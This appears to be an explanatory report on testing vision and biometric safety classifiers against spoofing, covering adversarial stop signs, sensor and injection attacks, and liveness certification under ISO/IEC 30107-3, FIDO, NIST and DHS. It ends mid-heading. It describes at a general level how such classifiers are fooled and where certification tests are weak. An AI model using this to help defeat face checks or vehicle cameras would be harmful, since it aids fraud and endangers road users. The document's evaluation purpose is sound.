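# Testing learned classifiers against physical and sensor-level spoofing

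## Attacks on a classifier through the world and the sensor

A safety classifier is a learned model, meaning that its developers fitted it to a large set of labelled examples instead of writing out rules. Its output allows, blocks or triggers something that protects people or assets. Face-unlock software may use a safety classifier to check that a live person is in front of the phone, and a baggage scanner may use one to flag a bag that holds a weapon. Both take their input from a sensor, so a person who can change what reaches the sensor, or what leaves it, may be able to change the classifier's output without touching the model. Testers try to find out how easily this can be done before anyone relies on the classifier. They test one exact product, version and configuration, called the item under test, because a result for one camera or software release may not hold for the next.

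A car camera that must recognise stop signs is a good running example, partly because such cameras are so common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least 13 of them use sign-reading cameras.

### From the sign to the brakes

Light reflects off the sign and enters the lens. The image sensor turns the light into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, and cables and software carry the numbers to a computer. These steps make up the data path. On the computer, the classifier, here an object detector, outputs boxes around objects in the picture, each with a label and a score. Other software tracks each object from frame to frame, combines the camera data with data from other sensors, and determines whether to brake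 or to show a symbol on the dashboard.

An attacker can interfere at three points before data reaches the classifier. A physical attack changes an object, a person or a scene so that the classifier errs, for instance by putting stickers on a sign. A sensor signal attack aims light, sound or radio energy at the sensor so that it registers something that is not there or misses something that is. A crude example is shining a bright beam into a camera lens. An injection attack replaces the sensor's data after capture but before it reaches the classifier, for instance by substituting a recording of an empty road for the live video.

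*Sensor Security* (2022) uses a pressure sensor to distinguish changing the scene from attacking the sensor. If the pressure in the room really is wrong, the sensor measures it correctly, and the case is outside the paper's scope. The paper covers attacks that drive the sensing element itself with a fake signal. For the car, projecting light onto the sign changes the scene, while aiming light into the camera attacks the sensor. Sensor attacks work because a transducer, the part that converts a physical quantity into an electrical one, cannot distinguish a genuine input from a fake one, and the electronics behind it accept whatever it outputs.

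Such attackers vary greatly in how much control they have. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) defines separate levels of security for attackers who can only disrupt a reading and those who can write a precise waveform into it. Disruption may be enough to make a classifier miss a stop sign, but adding a nonexistent sign to a camera's output should take far finer control.

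In sensor security, "signal injection" means energy aimed at the hardware, while biometric testers use "injection" for data that enters after capture. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) also covers electromagnetic waves that enter the wires between sensor and processor, which fall between the two meanings. Below, "injection attack" has the biometric meaning.

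Who holds the device matters most for injection. An attacker can use a virtual camera, which is a program that poses as a camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test of face software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a virtual camera on a personal device is hard to tell from the real one. A fraudster who opens an account remotely usually does so on his own phone. To make a stranger's car run a stop sign by injection, an attacker would first have to get into the car's wiring or software, which is probably harder.

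Much of the early research on fooling image classifiers assumed that the attacker could alter the model's input directly. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers computed a change to the pixel values, added it to a stored image and fed the result to the model. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker who can only alter a road sign needs a pattern that survives printing, changing light, the lens, and every distance and angle from which an approaching car films the sign. The same paper cites an earlier finding that altered objects which fooled image classifiers did not fool two common object detectors in their standard configuration. Pixel changes become a practical concern when the attacker can alter the data between the camera and the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists one such attack, which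 intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. A purely digital test is therefore relevant to a deployed camera only if someone can also explain how the attacker reaches the data.

Physical tests are also limited by range. At 60 km/h a car needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road, according to a government table that Zhao and colleagues cite, but the earlier physical attacks they reviewed worked at 12 metres at most. A car maker could have learned little from those shorter-range results about what would happen when the car has to start braking. Zhao and colleagues' own altered objects worked at distances from 1 to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

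A classifier's wrong output must pass through later stages of the system before it causes harm. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. It represents each attack as a chain of errors that runs from the sensor through tracking, prediction and planning to a physical consequence, with a condition on every link. In one example, an attacker creates a false vehicle by spoofing a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A false vehicle just ahead would make the car brake hard, but producing one nearer than five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. It is more feasible to produce one at middle distance that moves and persists over many frames. The car's prediction software can extend that vehicle's path into a collision course, and the planner still brakes. The later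 stages can therefore filter an error out or make it worse. These chains are based on expert judgement about published attacks, and they are more useful for deciding where to test than for predicting what a given car will do.

An altered stop sign that fools the detector may still fail to fool the later stages of a driving system. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, filmed altered stop signs in a laboratory, and a leading detector of the time failed to recognise them in over 85% of the video frames. The detector did recognise the sign in the remaining frames, and Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A handful of those frames, perhaps a single one, could therefore defeat the attack. An attack success rate, the share of attack trials that produce the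 effect the attacker wants, means little until the tester states whether it was measured for single frames, tracked objects or the whole system.

### Hiding and appearing

A hiding attack makes the classifier miss an object that is present, so a car might approach a stop sign without detecting it. In an appearing attack, the classifier reports an object that is absent, and the car might brake for a poster on a fence. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds two more goals, causing any wrong label and causing a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. The two basic terms still cover most of what a tester needs, because labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign hides one sign and makes another appear.

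A test of an appearing attack has to check that people do not take the object for the target sign. Without this check, which hiding attacks do not need, a tester may count a detector's correct recognition of a stop sign as a successful attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) accepts an object as an appearing attack only if it passes this check and would also look unremarkable in daily life. In the paper's user study, 21% of participants took the paper's own object for a normal sign. A rival design that carried the word STOP looked realistic to 63% of participants, but 68% identified it as a stop sign, which disqualified it.

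Biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodily features, has its own terms for these attacks. Ngan and colleagues use impersonation for an attacker who wants to pass as somebody else, say to get into a bank account, and evasion for one who wants to go unrecognised, say in a casino. Impersonation roughly corresponds to appearing, since the system reports a person who is not there, and evasion roughly corresponds to hiding. But anyone who passes as another person also avoids recognition as himself, so Ngan and colleagues count impersonation as a form of evasion too. A face system may also contain a second classifier that only detects masks and photographs, and both kinds of attacker are hiding something from that classifier.

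Machine-learning papers use "evasion" much more broadly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that NIST publishes as AI 100-2, applies the word to attacks that alter an input at run time to change the model's prediction, in whichever direction. Attacks that extract private data or waste the system's energy have other names. One of its examples is a wave of more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me, a US identity-verification service, in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of other people, to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. A biometric tester would call much of that impersonation. When a supplier claims that a product "resists evasion", it is therefore worth asking which definition the supplier is using.

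| Effect on the classifier | Traffic-sign research | Eykholt and colleagues | Biometrics | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses something present | hiding | disappearance | evasion | evasion |
| Reports something absent | appearing | creation | impersonation | evasion |

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector's raw output is a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The detectors that Zhao and colleagues attacked give each candidate object a confidence that the box holds anything at all and a probability for each label. If either figure drops below its threshold, the stop sign is gone from the output. With a single score *s* and a single threshold *T*, the two basic errors are:

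miss rate at *T* = (images with a stop sign and *s* < *T*) ÷ (all images with a stop sign)

false alarm rate at *T* = (images without a stop sign and *s* ≥ *T*) ÷ (all images without a stop sign)

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 images of each kind, the detector misses 20 signs and raises 50 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8, it misses 90 signs and raises 5 false alarms. The model is the same at both thresholds. Plotting the pair of error rates for every possible threshold produces a trade-off curve. Biometric reports usually plot misses against false alarms and call the result a detection error trade-off (DET) curve. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve used in machine learning contains the same information but shows correct detections instead of misses.

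To compare two products fairly, a tester must fix one error rate and compare the other. Ngan and colleagues report both the miss rate when 1% of legitimate images cause a false alarm and the false alarm rate when 1% of attacks get through. Biometric testers call the miss rate APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) and the false alarm rate BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate). Which figure matters depends on the application. An automatic passport gate handles crowds of honest travellers and cannot stop many of them, while a bank may accept more false alarms to keep fraud out.

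The threshold also affects how hard an attack is. A hiding attack has to push the score of a real sign below *T*, and an appearing attack has to lift the score of something else above it. Lowering *T* therefore makes hiding harder and appearing easier. A supplier could make a detector look very resistant to hiding attacks by lowering *T* until the detector reports many stop signs that aren't there. Readers would not be able to tell from a test report that gives the hiding result without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

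### What the tester knows about the model

Testers usually describe an attacker by what he knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box when he has little or none. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when he knows the architecture but not the parameters. Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and read the scores, some get only the final decision, and some get nothing back.

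An attacker who can see the classifier's outputs can work by trial and error, and according to Vassilev and colleagues recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many to an online service is easy, but each query against a car means putting another sign in front of the camera. An attacker who can't see any outputs usually relies on transfer, building the attack on a model he does have and hoping it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues chose this set-up for their tests because makers keep commercial sign recognition closed and no general method exists to reverse-engineer it. Transfer can work well between research models. Zhao and colleagues reached success rates of up to 72% outdoors against detectors they had not used to design their attacks.

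A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the tester knew more about the model. If a team with full access to the model cannot fool it, an outsider probably cannot either, whereas a failed transfer attack may only show that the team picked the wrong stand-in model. A successful attack, however, is stronger evidence of a practical threat when the tester knew less, because an outsider could repeat a black-box attack but might never find the weakness that a white-box attack exploits. Real attackers also do not always use the methods that researchers study. Vassilev and colleagues report on a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, where investigators looked through 4,600 images that the classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 that somebody had altered to fool it. The alterations were cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

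### Error rates, stored attacks and red teams

People use "testing" for three activities that support quite different conclusions. The most familiar is measuring error on ordinary inputs, such as unaltered stop signs in rain, at dusk and behind branches. This gives the normal miss and false alarm rates, which every test needs. It gives very little information about attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs the classifier gets wrong instead of drawing them at random from ordinary traffic.

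A tester can also measure error on a fixed set of attacks. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms on the same stored images of masks, photographs and other attacks, which made the comparison repeatable and gave each error rate a known statistical uncertainty. The error rates apply only to the attacks in the set, and Ngan and colleagues acknowledge that the range of possible attack objects is open-ended. A developer who learns what the set contains can also tune a product to it, so NIST initially withheld the list of attack types.

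In red-team testing, people search for an attack that works against the particular item being tested. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues defines red teaming as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. For the stop-sign camera, a red team would try a design, watch what the car does, change the design and try again. The team may well build adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues favour this over replaying known attacks. Past results support that preference, since researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Red teaming cannot provide an error rate. A successful attack shows that the weakness exists, but a failure to find one depends on who was on the team, how long they had and what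 they knew, and a report that omits those facts is hard to use.

Biometrics and machine-learning security developed separate testing traditions. Biometric testers follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107, which defines the terms and error rates they use, while machine-learning researchers mostly publish attack success rates against models and set-ups they choose themselves. Vassilev and colleagues note that different communities still use notably different terms, and they call for work to bridge the differences.

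## Laboratory certification of liveness detection under ISO/IEC 30107-3

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the part of the biometric standard that covers testing and reporting. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the current edition (ISO, 2023). The standard deals only with presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the capture device an artefact or a human feature to interfere with the system, for example by holding a photograph up to a phone. It does not cover injection attacks. The component that looks for presentation attacks is the presentation attack detector, and suppliers usually call its job liveness detection.

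The standard explains how to plan a test, which error rates to calculate and what to disclose, but it sets no pass mark. The Czech national edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), has the clauses in English, and its conformance clause applies to the evaluation, not the product. A supplier who says a product "passed ISO 30107-3" has therefore told a buyer which rules the laboratory followed, but not how many masks fooled it. Pass marks come from certification schemes, such as the one that the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, sets out in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). That scheme covers biometric sensors in sign-in devices and remote identity checks that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

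### From the item under test to the report

To test a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face, a laboratory first specifies the phone model, camera, software version and settings under test. If a supplier wants one certificate for a range of designs, such as sensors under glass of different thicknesses, the FIDO Alliance requires samples that represent the range. The supplier chooses the decision threshold, and the laboratory uses the same one for honest users and attackers.

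The laboratory then states whether it is testing impersonation or evasion. The standard calls the attacker an impostor in the first case and a concealer in the second, and lists what each needs. Both need an artefact that the detector classifies as natural and that passes any image quality checks. The impostor's artefact must also match the owner's stored face, while the concealer's should not match any stored face.

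Next the laboratory chooses the attack instrument species, which are groups of instruments made by the same method, such as paper masks of different faces cut and folded in the same way. The FIDO Alliance requires fourteen species. Six are Level A, which a layman can make within a day using standard equipment, and eight are Level B, which may take up to a week and require some proficiency. For faces, Level A includes printed photographs, photographs on a screen and videos from cheap deepfake software that animates a single picture. Level B includes paper masks and genuine video of the person. The test does not include Level C, which covers silicone masks, theatrical masks and 3D-printed faces.

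The fourteen species may be less varied than they sound, because FIDO counts each make and model of printer as a separate species, and does the same for phones, tablets and monitors that display a picture. A laboratory could in principle fill much of its list with a few kinds of attack tried on different equipment, but it must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the technology in the product, and FIDO's biometric secretariat must approve the selection.

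The laboratory recruits and enrols 15 people and makes one artefact per person for each species, 210 in all. It also checks the quality of the artefacts, for instance by trying them on a similar system with no attack detector. Without this check, a badly printed face that no system would recognise could count as an attack that the detector stopped. According to the standard, artefacts tend to be better when the person cooperates, so a laboratory that photographs a willing volunteer may be working with better material than a thief would have.

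FIDO's procedure calls for ten transactions with each artefact, or 150 per species and 2,100 overall. A transaction is the exchange that ends in an accept or a reject. It can include several attempts and should last no more than 30 seconds. The presenter keeps showing the artefact until the phone accepts it or the attempts run out, with some natural variation between transactions. In an impostor test, the standard bars people from presenting artefacts to a system they are enrolled in, because the phone might detect their own features beneath the mask.

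The standard describes a two-phase search for effective artefacts. Evaluators first try a range of artefacts, then test each one that fooled the detector much more extensively. They choose the error rate above which an artefact counts as successful. The strictest choice is 0%, under which two acceptances are enough, one in each phase. If an artefact falls short, the evaluators should still make a special effort to improve its recipe or the way they present it. A rate measured after such tuning reflects a practised attacker with a refined artefact, and will usually be higher than a first-try rate. FIDO's fixed ten transactions per artefact leave less room for tuning, although the four tailored species restore some.

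The laboratory also has to measure how often the phone rejects honest users, since a detector that rejected everybody would stop every mask. Deciding what counts as a bona fide presentation is difficult. In the standard's example, a supplier defines proper use of a fingerprint reader as use with clean fingers. Excluding everyone else from the test could make the product look better than it is, because false alarms may be most common among people whose fingers are good enough for recognition but only just meet the supplier's instructions. The standard also recommends more bona fide presentations than the "Rule of 30" requires. Under this rule of thumb from biometric testing, an error rate is reasonably precise only after at least 30 errors have been observed. If the phone wrongly rejects 3% of its owners' attempts, observing 30 errors takes about 1,000 presentations.

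The test report must give the number of artefacts, artefact species and people, how experienced the people were with presentation attacks, what the evaluators knew about the detector, and any changes to the artefact recipes during testing. It must also include the number of presenters who could not get an artefact to work. Public summaries may leave out recipes and specific weaknesses, which is sensible, but a buyer may then see much less than the supplier does.

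### Detector, capture subsystem and full system

Which error rates a laboratory can calculate depends on how much of the product's inner working it can see. In an evaluation of the detector alone, the product reports a decision or score for every presentation. The standard requires two classification error rates:

APCER for one species = (attack presentations of that species that the detector classifies as bona fide) ÷ (all attack presentations of that species)

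BPCER = (bona fide presentations that the detector classifies as attacks) ÷ (all bona fide presentations)

Sometimes the product does not react at all, and the standard has a separate pair of rates for this:

attack presentation non-response rate (APNRR) for one species = (attack presentations of that species that get no response) ÷ (all attack presentations of that species)

bona fide presentation non-response rate (BPNRR) = (bona fide presentations that get no response) ÷ (all bona fide presentations)

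The evaluator has to define a non-response, for example as no image within five seconds, and say when it also counts as a classification error. A high non-response rate for attacks can benefit the designer, since a non-response gives an attacker no information about how the detector works. The FIDO Alliance counts a non-response to an attack as a transaction but not as an error. If a product never responds to a material, the laboratory may stop after three artefacts and record a 0% success rate for that material, so not every 0% rate is based on 150 trials.

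In some products, the capture subsystem (the hardware and software that take the picture) combines the attack detector with ordinary quality checks, and the evaluator cannot observe them separately. If an iris camera rejects a printed eye, for example, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether it detected a fake or found the image too blurry. The laboratory then reports how often the subsystem captured a usable sample from each species of fake, and how often it failed to capture one from honest users. This is weaker evidence about the detector, because a fake rejected for blur may get through if it is made with a better printer.

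A full system adds the comparison with the stored face. For an impostor attack on a system that verifies a claimed identity, the main figure is:

IAPAR for one species = (impostor attack presentations of that species that the whole system accepts) ÷ (all impostor attack presentations of that species)

A full system can score well even when its detector is poor. Suppose a phone's detector lets through 40 of 100 masks, and the comparison software recognises the owner in 10 of those. APCER is 40%, but IAPAR is only 10%. The phone's owner may reasonably care about the 10%. A casino that wants to spot banned gamblers should worry about the other 30 masks, which looked real and matched the wrong person or nobody. The standard has separate rates for concealers, who try to avoid being recognised, and a buyer can learn little about those attacks from IAPAR.

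IAPAR also depends on the threshold for matching faces. A system that rejects nearly everybody will reject most impostors too. The 2023 edition added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) to show this cost. At a given threshold τ:

RIAPAR(τ) = IAPAR(τ) + false reject rate(τ)

The false reject rate is the share of honest users' transactions that the system wrongly rejects. In the standard's first illustration, a very strict threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% but a false reject rate of 65%, so RIAPAR is 65%. A looser threshold cuts the false reject rate to 1% but raises IAPAR to 41%, for a total RIAPAR of 42%. In a second illustration, a better-chosen threshold gives an IAPAR of 3% and a false reject rate of 4%, so RIAPAR is 7%.

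RIAPAR treats a successful impostor and a rejected owner as equally bad, which few banks or phone makers would accept. A RIAPAR of 7% could also mean that 7% of impostors were accepted and no owners were rejected. Oddly, the same standard forbids combining APCER and BPCER into one figure, though it allows BPCER at a fixed APCER as a single-number summary. BPCER20, for example, is the BPCER when APCER is 5%, or one in 20. RIAPAR is useful for exposing a low IAPAR that depends on a threshold too strict for practical use, but reports need to give its two components alongside it.

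### Why spoof testing differs from accuracy testing

In ordinary biometric accuracy testing, a laboratory recruits people who represent the expected users, and the error rates should not change much if it recruits a different group. According to the standard's introduction, this approach fails for attacks because nobody has a list of all possible species of attack instrument from which to draw a representative sample. With fingerprints, the material's age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture can each affect the detector, so tens of thousands of species can easily be defined from known materials alone. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not carry over to the next new material.

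Accuracy tests assume cooperative users, but an attack's success rate can change dramatically with the tester's knowledge and experience. An attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) above zero means only that an artefact of the tested species can work. A different tester might do better or worse with the same recipe, so the measured rate depends on the tester as well as the product. Because no one has a good model of how skilled attackers are, ISO considers it reasonable for a security evaluation to assume that they always use artefacts of the best possible quality.

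Attack detectors are also often harder to test on stored data than matching software is. A developer can run a database of face images through new matching software overnight, but attack detectors often use additional sensors, and recordings from one device may be useless for another. In many cases, a laboratory therefore has to present physical artefacts to the product itself. NIST could use stored images in its test because the algorithms it compared need only images.

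ISO concludes that error rates are not necessarily comparable between similar tests or reproducible by different laboratories. This is a serious limitation because a certificate's value depends on another accredited laboratory reaching roughly the same answer. FIDO Alliance tries to reduce the differences by collecting recipes and having its secretariat ensure that the species are "relatively equivalent" between laboratories. This helps make the choice of attacks consistent, but probably does less about differences in how skilfully testers make a paper mask or angle it towards a camera. The requirements do not include independent tests of the same product by two laboratories, which would be the most direct way to find out how closely they agree.

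### The worst species

Because species differ so much, the average across them can mislead. ISO gives an example with two systems and ten species. System 1 stops nine species completely and never stops the tenth. System 2 stops 85% of the presentations of every species. With 100 presentations of each species, the results would be:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, species 1 to 9 | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
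| Successful attacks, species 10 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Attacks stopped overall | 90% | 85% |
| Success rate of the worst species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but a security analyst would usually prefer System 2. Anyone who discovers the tenth species can defeat System 1 every time and tell others how to do the same. The average is also easy to manipulate. Adding ten more species that System 1 stops would raise its overall figure to 95% without making it safer against the tenth species.

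The standard recommends that a statement about a given attack potential, meaning a level of attacker capability, use the highest APCER among the tested species at or below that level. This assumes that an attacker will choose the most effective method within his means. The same idea applies to IAPAR. The standard adds that attackers may use untested species, which makes the maximum a safer guide than the average, though it may still be too low.

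System 2 can still be the worse choice. If attackers cannot use the tenth species, perhaps because it is a bulky mask that a guard at the door would notice, System 1 stops every attack and System 2 lets 15% through. If an attacker uses the tenth species with probability *q*, the chance of success on a single try is *q* against System 1 and 15% against System 2, so System 1 is better whenever *q* is below 15%. It is therefore better against an attacker who picks one of the ten species at random, for whom *q* is 10%. The choice depends on whether attackers can learn about the weakness and exploit it under the system's operating conditions, which cannot be determined from the error rates alone.

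### What a result of zero proves

A test with no successful attacks does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no attack succeeds in 150 trials of one species, the 95% upper bound on that species' success rate is about 2.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the Rule of 3, gives nearly the same answer. If the laboratory spreads those 150 trials over ten species, each gets only 15 and the bound for each rises to 18.1%. A species that works 10% of the time would produce no success in 15 trials about one time in five. Presenting the attacks takes similar effort in both tests, and a supplier could advertise "no successful attacks in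 150" after either, so a reader needs to know the number of trials per species.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which is less plausible when the same artefact is reused. FIDO's 150 trials per species come from 15 artefacts used ten times each. In the extreme case, where each artefact either always works or never works, repeat trials would add no information. The laboratory would then have only 15 useful trials, and the upper bound would again be 18.1%. The effective number of trials is probably between 15 and 150. Varying the angle and lighting may make repeat trials more informative, but making more artefacts would help more directly.

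Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. At 7% per attempt, it is about 30%. Five is a realistic number because the FIDO Alliance limits its remote face checks to five transactions and uses five as its example for sign-in devices, which may then fall back on something like a PIN. Laboratories normally turn this limit off during testing, and the published rate is per transaction. Dependence between attempts helps the defender, because if a mask that fails once will always fail, the attacker's chance stays at 15% even after five tries.

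### FIDO's limits and other pass marks

FIDO's limits apply to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), so they cover the full system. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, as the active one for face verification.

| | Sign-in devices, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | Sign-in devices, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | Remote face checks |
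|---|---|---|---|
| Successes allowed per species | 22 of 150 (15%) | 10 of 150 (7%) | 10 of 150 (7%) |
| Successes allowed over all species | no separate limit | no separate limit | 84 of 2,100 (4%) |
| Limit on false rejects | 7%, or 5% for 1+ | 7%, or 5% for 2+ | 7% or 5%, depending on level and source of the document photo |

BioLevels 1+ and 2+ require 245 test subjects for ordinary accuracy, compared with 25 for the levels without the plus, but the spoofing test uses 15 subjects at every level. A buyer who is mainly worried about masks therefore gains no extra assurance against them from the larger accuracy test.

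FIDO also judges spoofing results more loosely than ordinary errors. For false rejects and false accepts, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must fall below the limit, which leaves some margin for chance. For attacks, FIDO compares the observed count directly with the limit. A product with 10 successful attacks in 150 trials passes at 7%, although the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 11% even if the trials are independent. With 22 successful attacks, the bound is about 20%.

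The test is still not easy to pass, because all fourteen species have to stay within the limit and chance can push any of them over. If a product had a 5% chance of accepting each attack and the trials were independent, it would meet the 7% limit on all fourteen species only about one time in seven. FIDO therefore expects suppliers to aim well below the limits. Chance can also let a weak product pass, though this is rarer. If one species truly succeeded 10% of the time and the others never did, the product would pass about 11% of the time.

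Committees set the limits on attack success rates, and FIDO has changed its limits substantially. A January 2018 draft required rates below 20% for five of six Level A species and three of four Level B species, and below 50% for every species tested. FIDO moved to a 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% option in 2021. Certificates from different years may therefore reflect different tests, even if the product names and levels look similar.

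The laboratory must also give suppliers the recipes, procedures and materials for the chosen species well in advance. This lets a supplier challenge an unfair artefact, but it makes it possible to tune a system to the test, which NIST tried to prevent by withholding its attack types.

The certificates contain much less information. One entry in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* covers version 9.0.3 of iProov's Dynamic Liveness, which Ingenium Biometrics tested under version 4.0 of the requirements. It lists a false accept rate of 0.021%, a false reject rate of 0.14%, a single IAPAR of 0.00% and an expiry date in January 2028. Because the entry includes the exact software version, a buyer can check whether it is the one on offer. The IAPAR is an excellent result for the tested species, but it does not cover the silicone masks that FIDO classes as Level C.

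A single pooled IAPAR leaves out more when it is above zero, because the successful attacks may all come from one species. Biometric Update reported, in *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*, that a fingerprint product had an IAPAR below 1% in 2,100 transactions. Ten successes, all from one species, would give a pooled rate of only 0.5% but a rate of 6.7% for that species. FIDO requires the laboratory's report to state the IAPAR of the most successful species. The laboratory may give the report only to the supplier and FIDO, but the supplier may share it, so a buyer can ask the supplier for it.

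iBeta, a commercial testing laboratory, also certifies products by level, but the levels are its own and ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no equivalent. Biometric Update's *iBeta report compares ISO and FIDO standards for biometric presentation attack testing* describes two main levels, of which iBeta's ISO testing requires only one and FIDO testing requires both. Suppliers using the ISO service can also choose between a liveness-only test and a full-system test. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) uses IAPAR for the full-system test, so the result is not interchangeable with an APCER from a liveness-only test. Readers can compare "iBeta Level 1" with a FIDO certificate only if they know the attack species, the number of presentations and the test mode. Google has separate spoof acceptance classes for Android devices, and NIST SP 800-63-4 sets criteria for digital identity services.

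Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, is much stricter about successful attacks. A companion standard on biometric evaluation, ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020), has clauses on minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains that after a product meets an error limit, evaluators try to build a "golden fake", an artefact that defeats it repeatedly. One such artefact within the chosen attack potential fails the product, however well it did in the first stage. Under FIDO's 7% limit, by contrast, a mask that unlocked a phone in all ten transactions would use up the allowance for its species, and the phone could still pass if the other fourteen masks of that species failed.

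## NIST's stored-image test and Homeland Security's live test

A FIDO certificate describes only one product, so buyers who want to compare several depend mainly on two US agencies. NIST ran dozens of algorithms on the same stored images, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) brought hundreds of volunteers to a test site in Maryland. Testing on stored images leaves out the camera, the user and the room. DHS included some of these, although it also scored many products on stored images.

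### The 2023 baseline

The September 2023 report by Ngan and colleagues, NIST IR 8491, covers passive software, which classifies a picture or video without asking the person to do anything. Forty-five developers submitted 82 prototype algorithms in January and February 2023. Entry was free, and each developer could submit up to two algorithms. NIST ran them on its own computers, using about 21,000 bona fide items and 20,000 attack items that the developers could not see. Most items were still photographs from a fixed colour camera, showing one cooperative person with a neutral expression near the centre of the frame.

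All 82 algorithms had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 also had a separate one for evasion. NIST reused the impersonation images in the evasion test, and the two functions often gave different results on them. The algorithm cyberlink-002 missed 13% of the 619 images of attack type 4 with its impersonation function and 63% with its evasion function, at the same false alarm rate. Ngan and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that developers aimed the two functions at different attacks. A casino that wants to catch disguised gamblers should therefore ask the supplier for the evasion result, even if the impersonation result looks excellent.

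### Two operating points

NIST set its own thresholds for each algorithm and attack type instead of using the developers' thresholds. It first fixed the false alarm rate at 1% to measure missed attacks (APCER at 1% BPCER), then fixed the missed attack rate at 1% to measure false alarms (BPCER at 1% APCER). Ngan and colleagues call the first measure convenience-focused and the second security-focused.

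| Attack type | Impersonation: lowest miss rate at 1% false alarms | Impersonation: lowest false alarm rate at 1% misses | Evasion: lowest miss rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unnamed) | 7% | 6.9% | 13% |
| 3 (flexible silicone masks) | 0% | 0.03% | 5% |
| 4 (unnamed) | 13% | 20% | 62% |
| 7 (unnamed) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 14% |
| 8 (photographs on paper or a tablet) | 0% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
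| 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6% |

For impersonation with type 4, cyberlink-002 was the best algorithm at the first operating point. It missed about 80 of the 619 attacks and falsely flagged about 212 of the 21,218 bona fide photographs. At the second point, aware-001 was best with 20% false alarms, compared with 20.7% for cyberlink-002. Moving cyberlink-002 from the first point to the second would cut its missed attacks to about 6 and raise its false alarms to about 4,400.

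Failures to process an image can greatly change an algorithm's ranking, because NIST counted each one as a detected attack with the highest possible score. Aware-001 failed on 3.5% of bona fide photographs, so no threshold could bring its false alarms down to 1% unless it also accepted every attack. NIST therefore lists it as missing 100% of type 1 attacks at the first operating point. The same thing happened to iproov-000, which failed on 1.6% of bona fide photographs. On type 1, it tied for last at the first operating point but had the lowest false alarm rate at the second, so a buyer who looked at only one of these figures could either pick or reject it.

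The table shows the best algorithm for each attack, and most of the others did far worse. About half of the 82 algorithms missed at least 90% of type 1 impersonation attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. NIST's announcement quoted Ngan as saying that some algorithms could catch two or three types but "none caught them all." The trade publication Biometric Update concluded more optimistically, in *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, that businesses using the best software could be confident of catching most spoof attempts. That conclusion is fair for photographs held up to a camera, but hard to reconcile with the type 4 results.

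Several algorithms caught nearly all of the silicone masks, which is surprising because FIDO puts these masks in its hardest class and leaves them out of its test. The set had only 207 silicone mask images, so an algorithm that caught every one could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, or more if many of the images show the same few masks.

### Why NIST left some attacks unnamed

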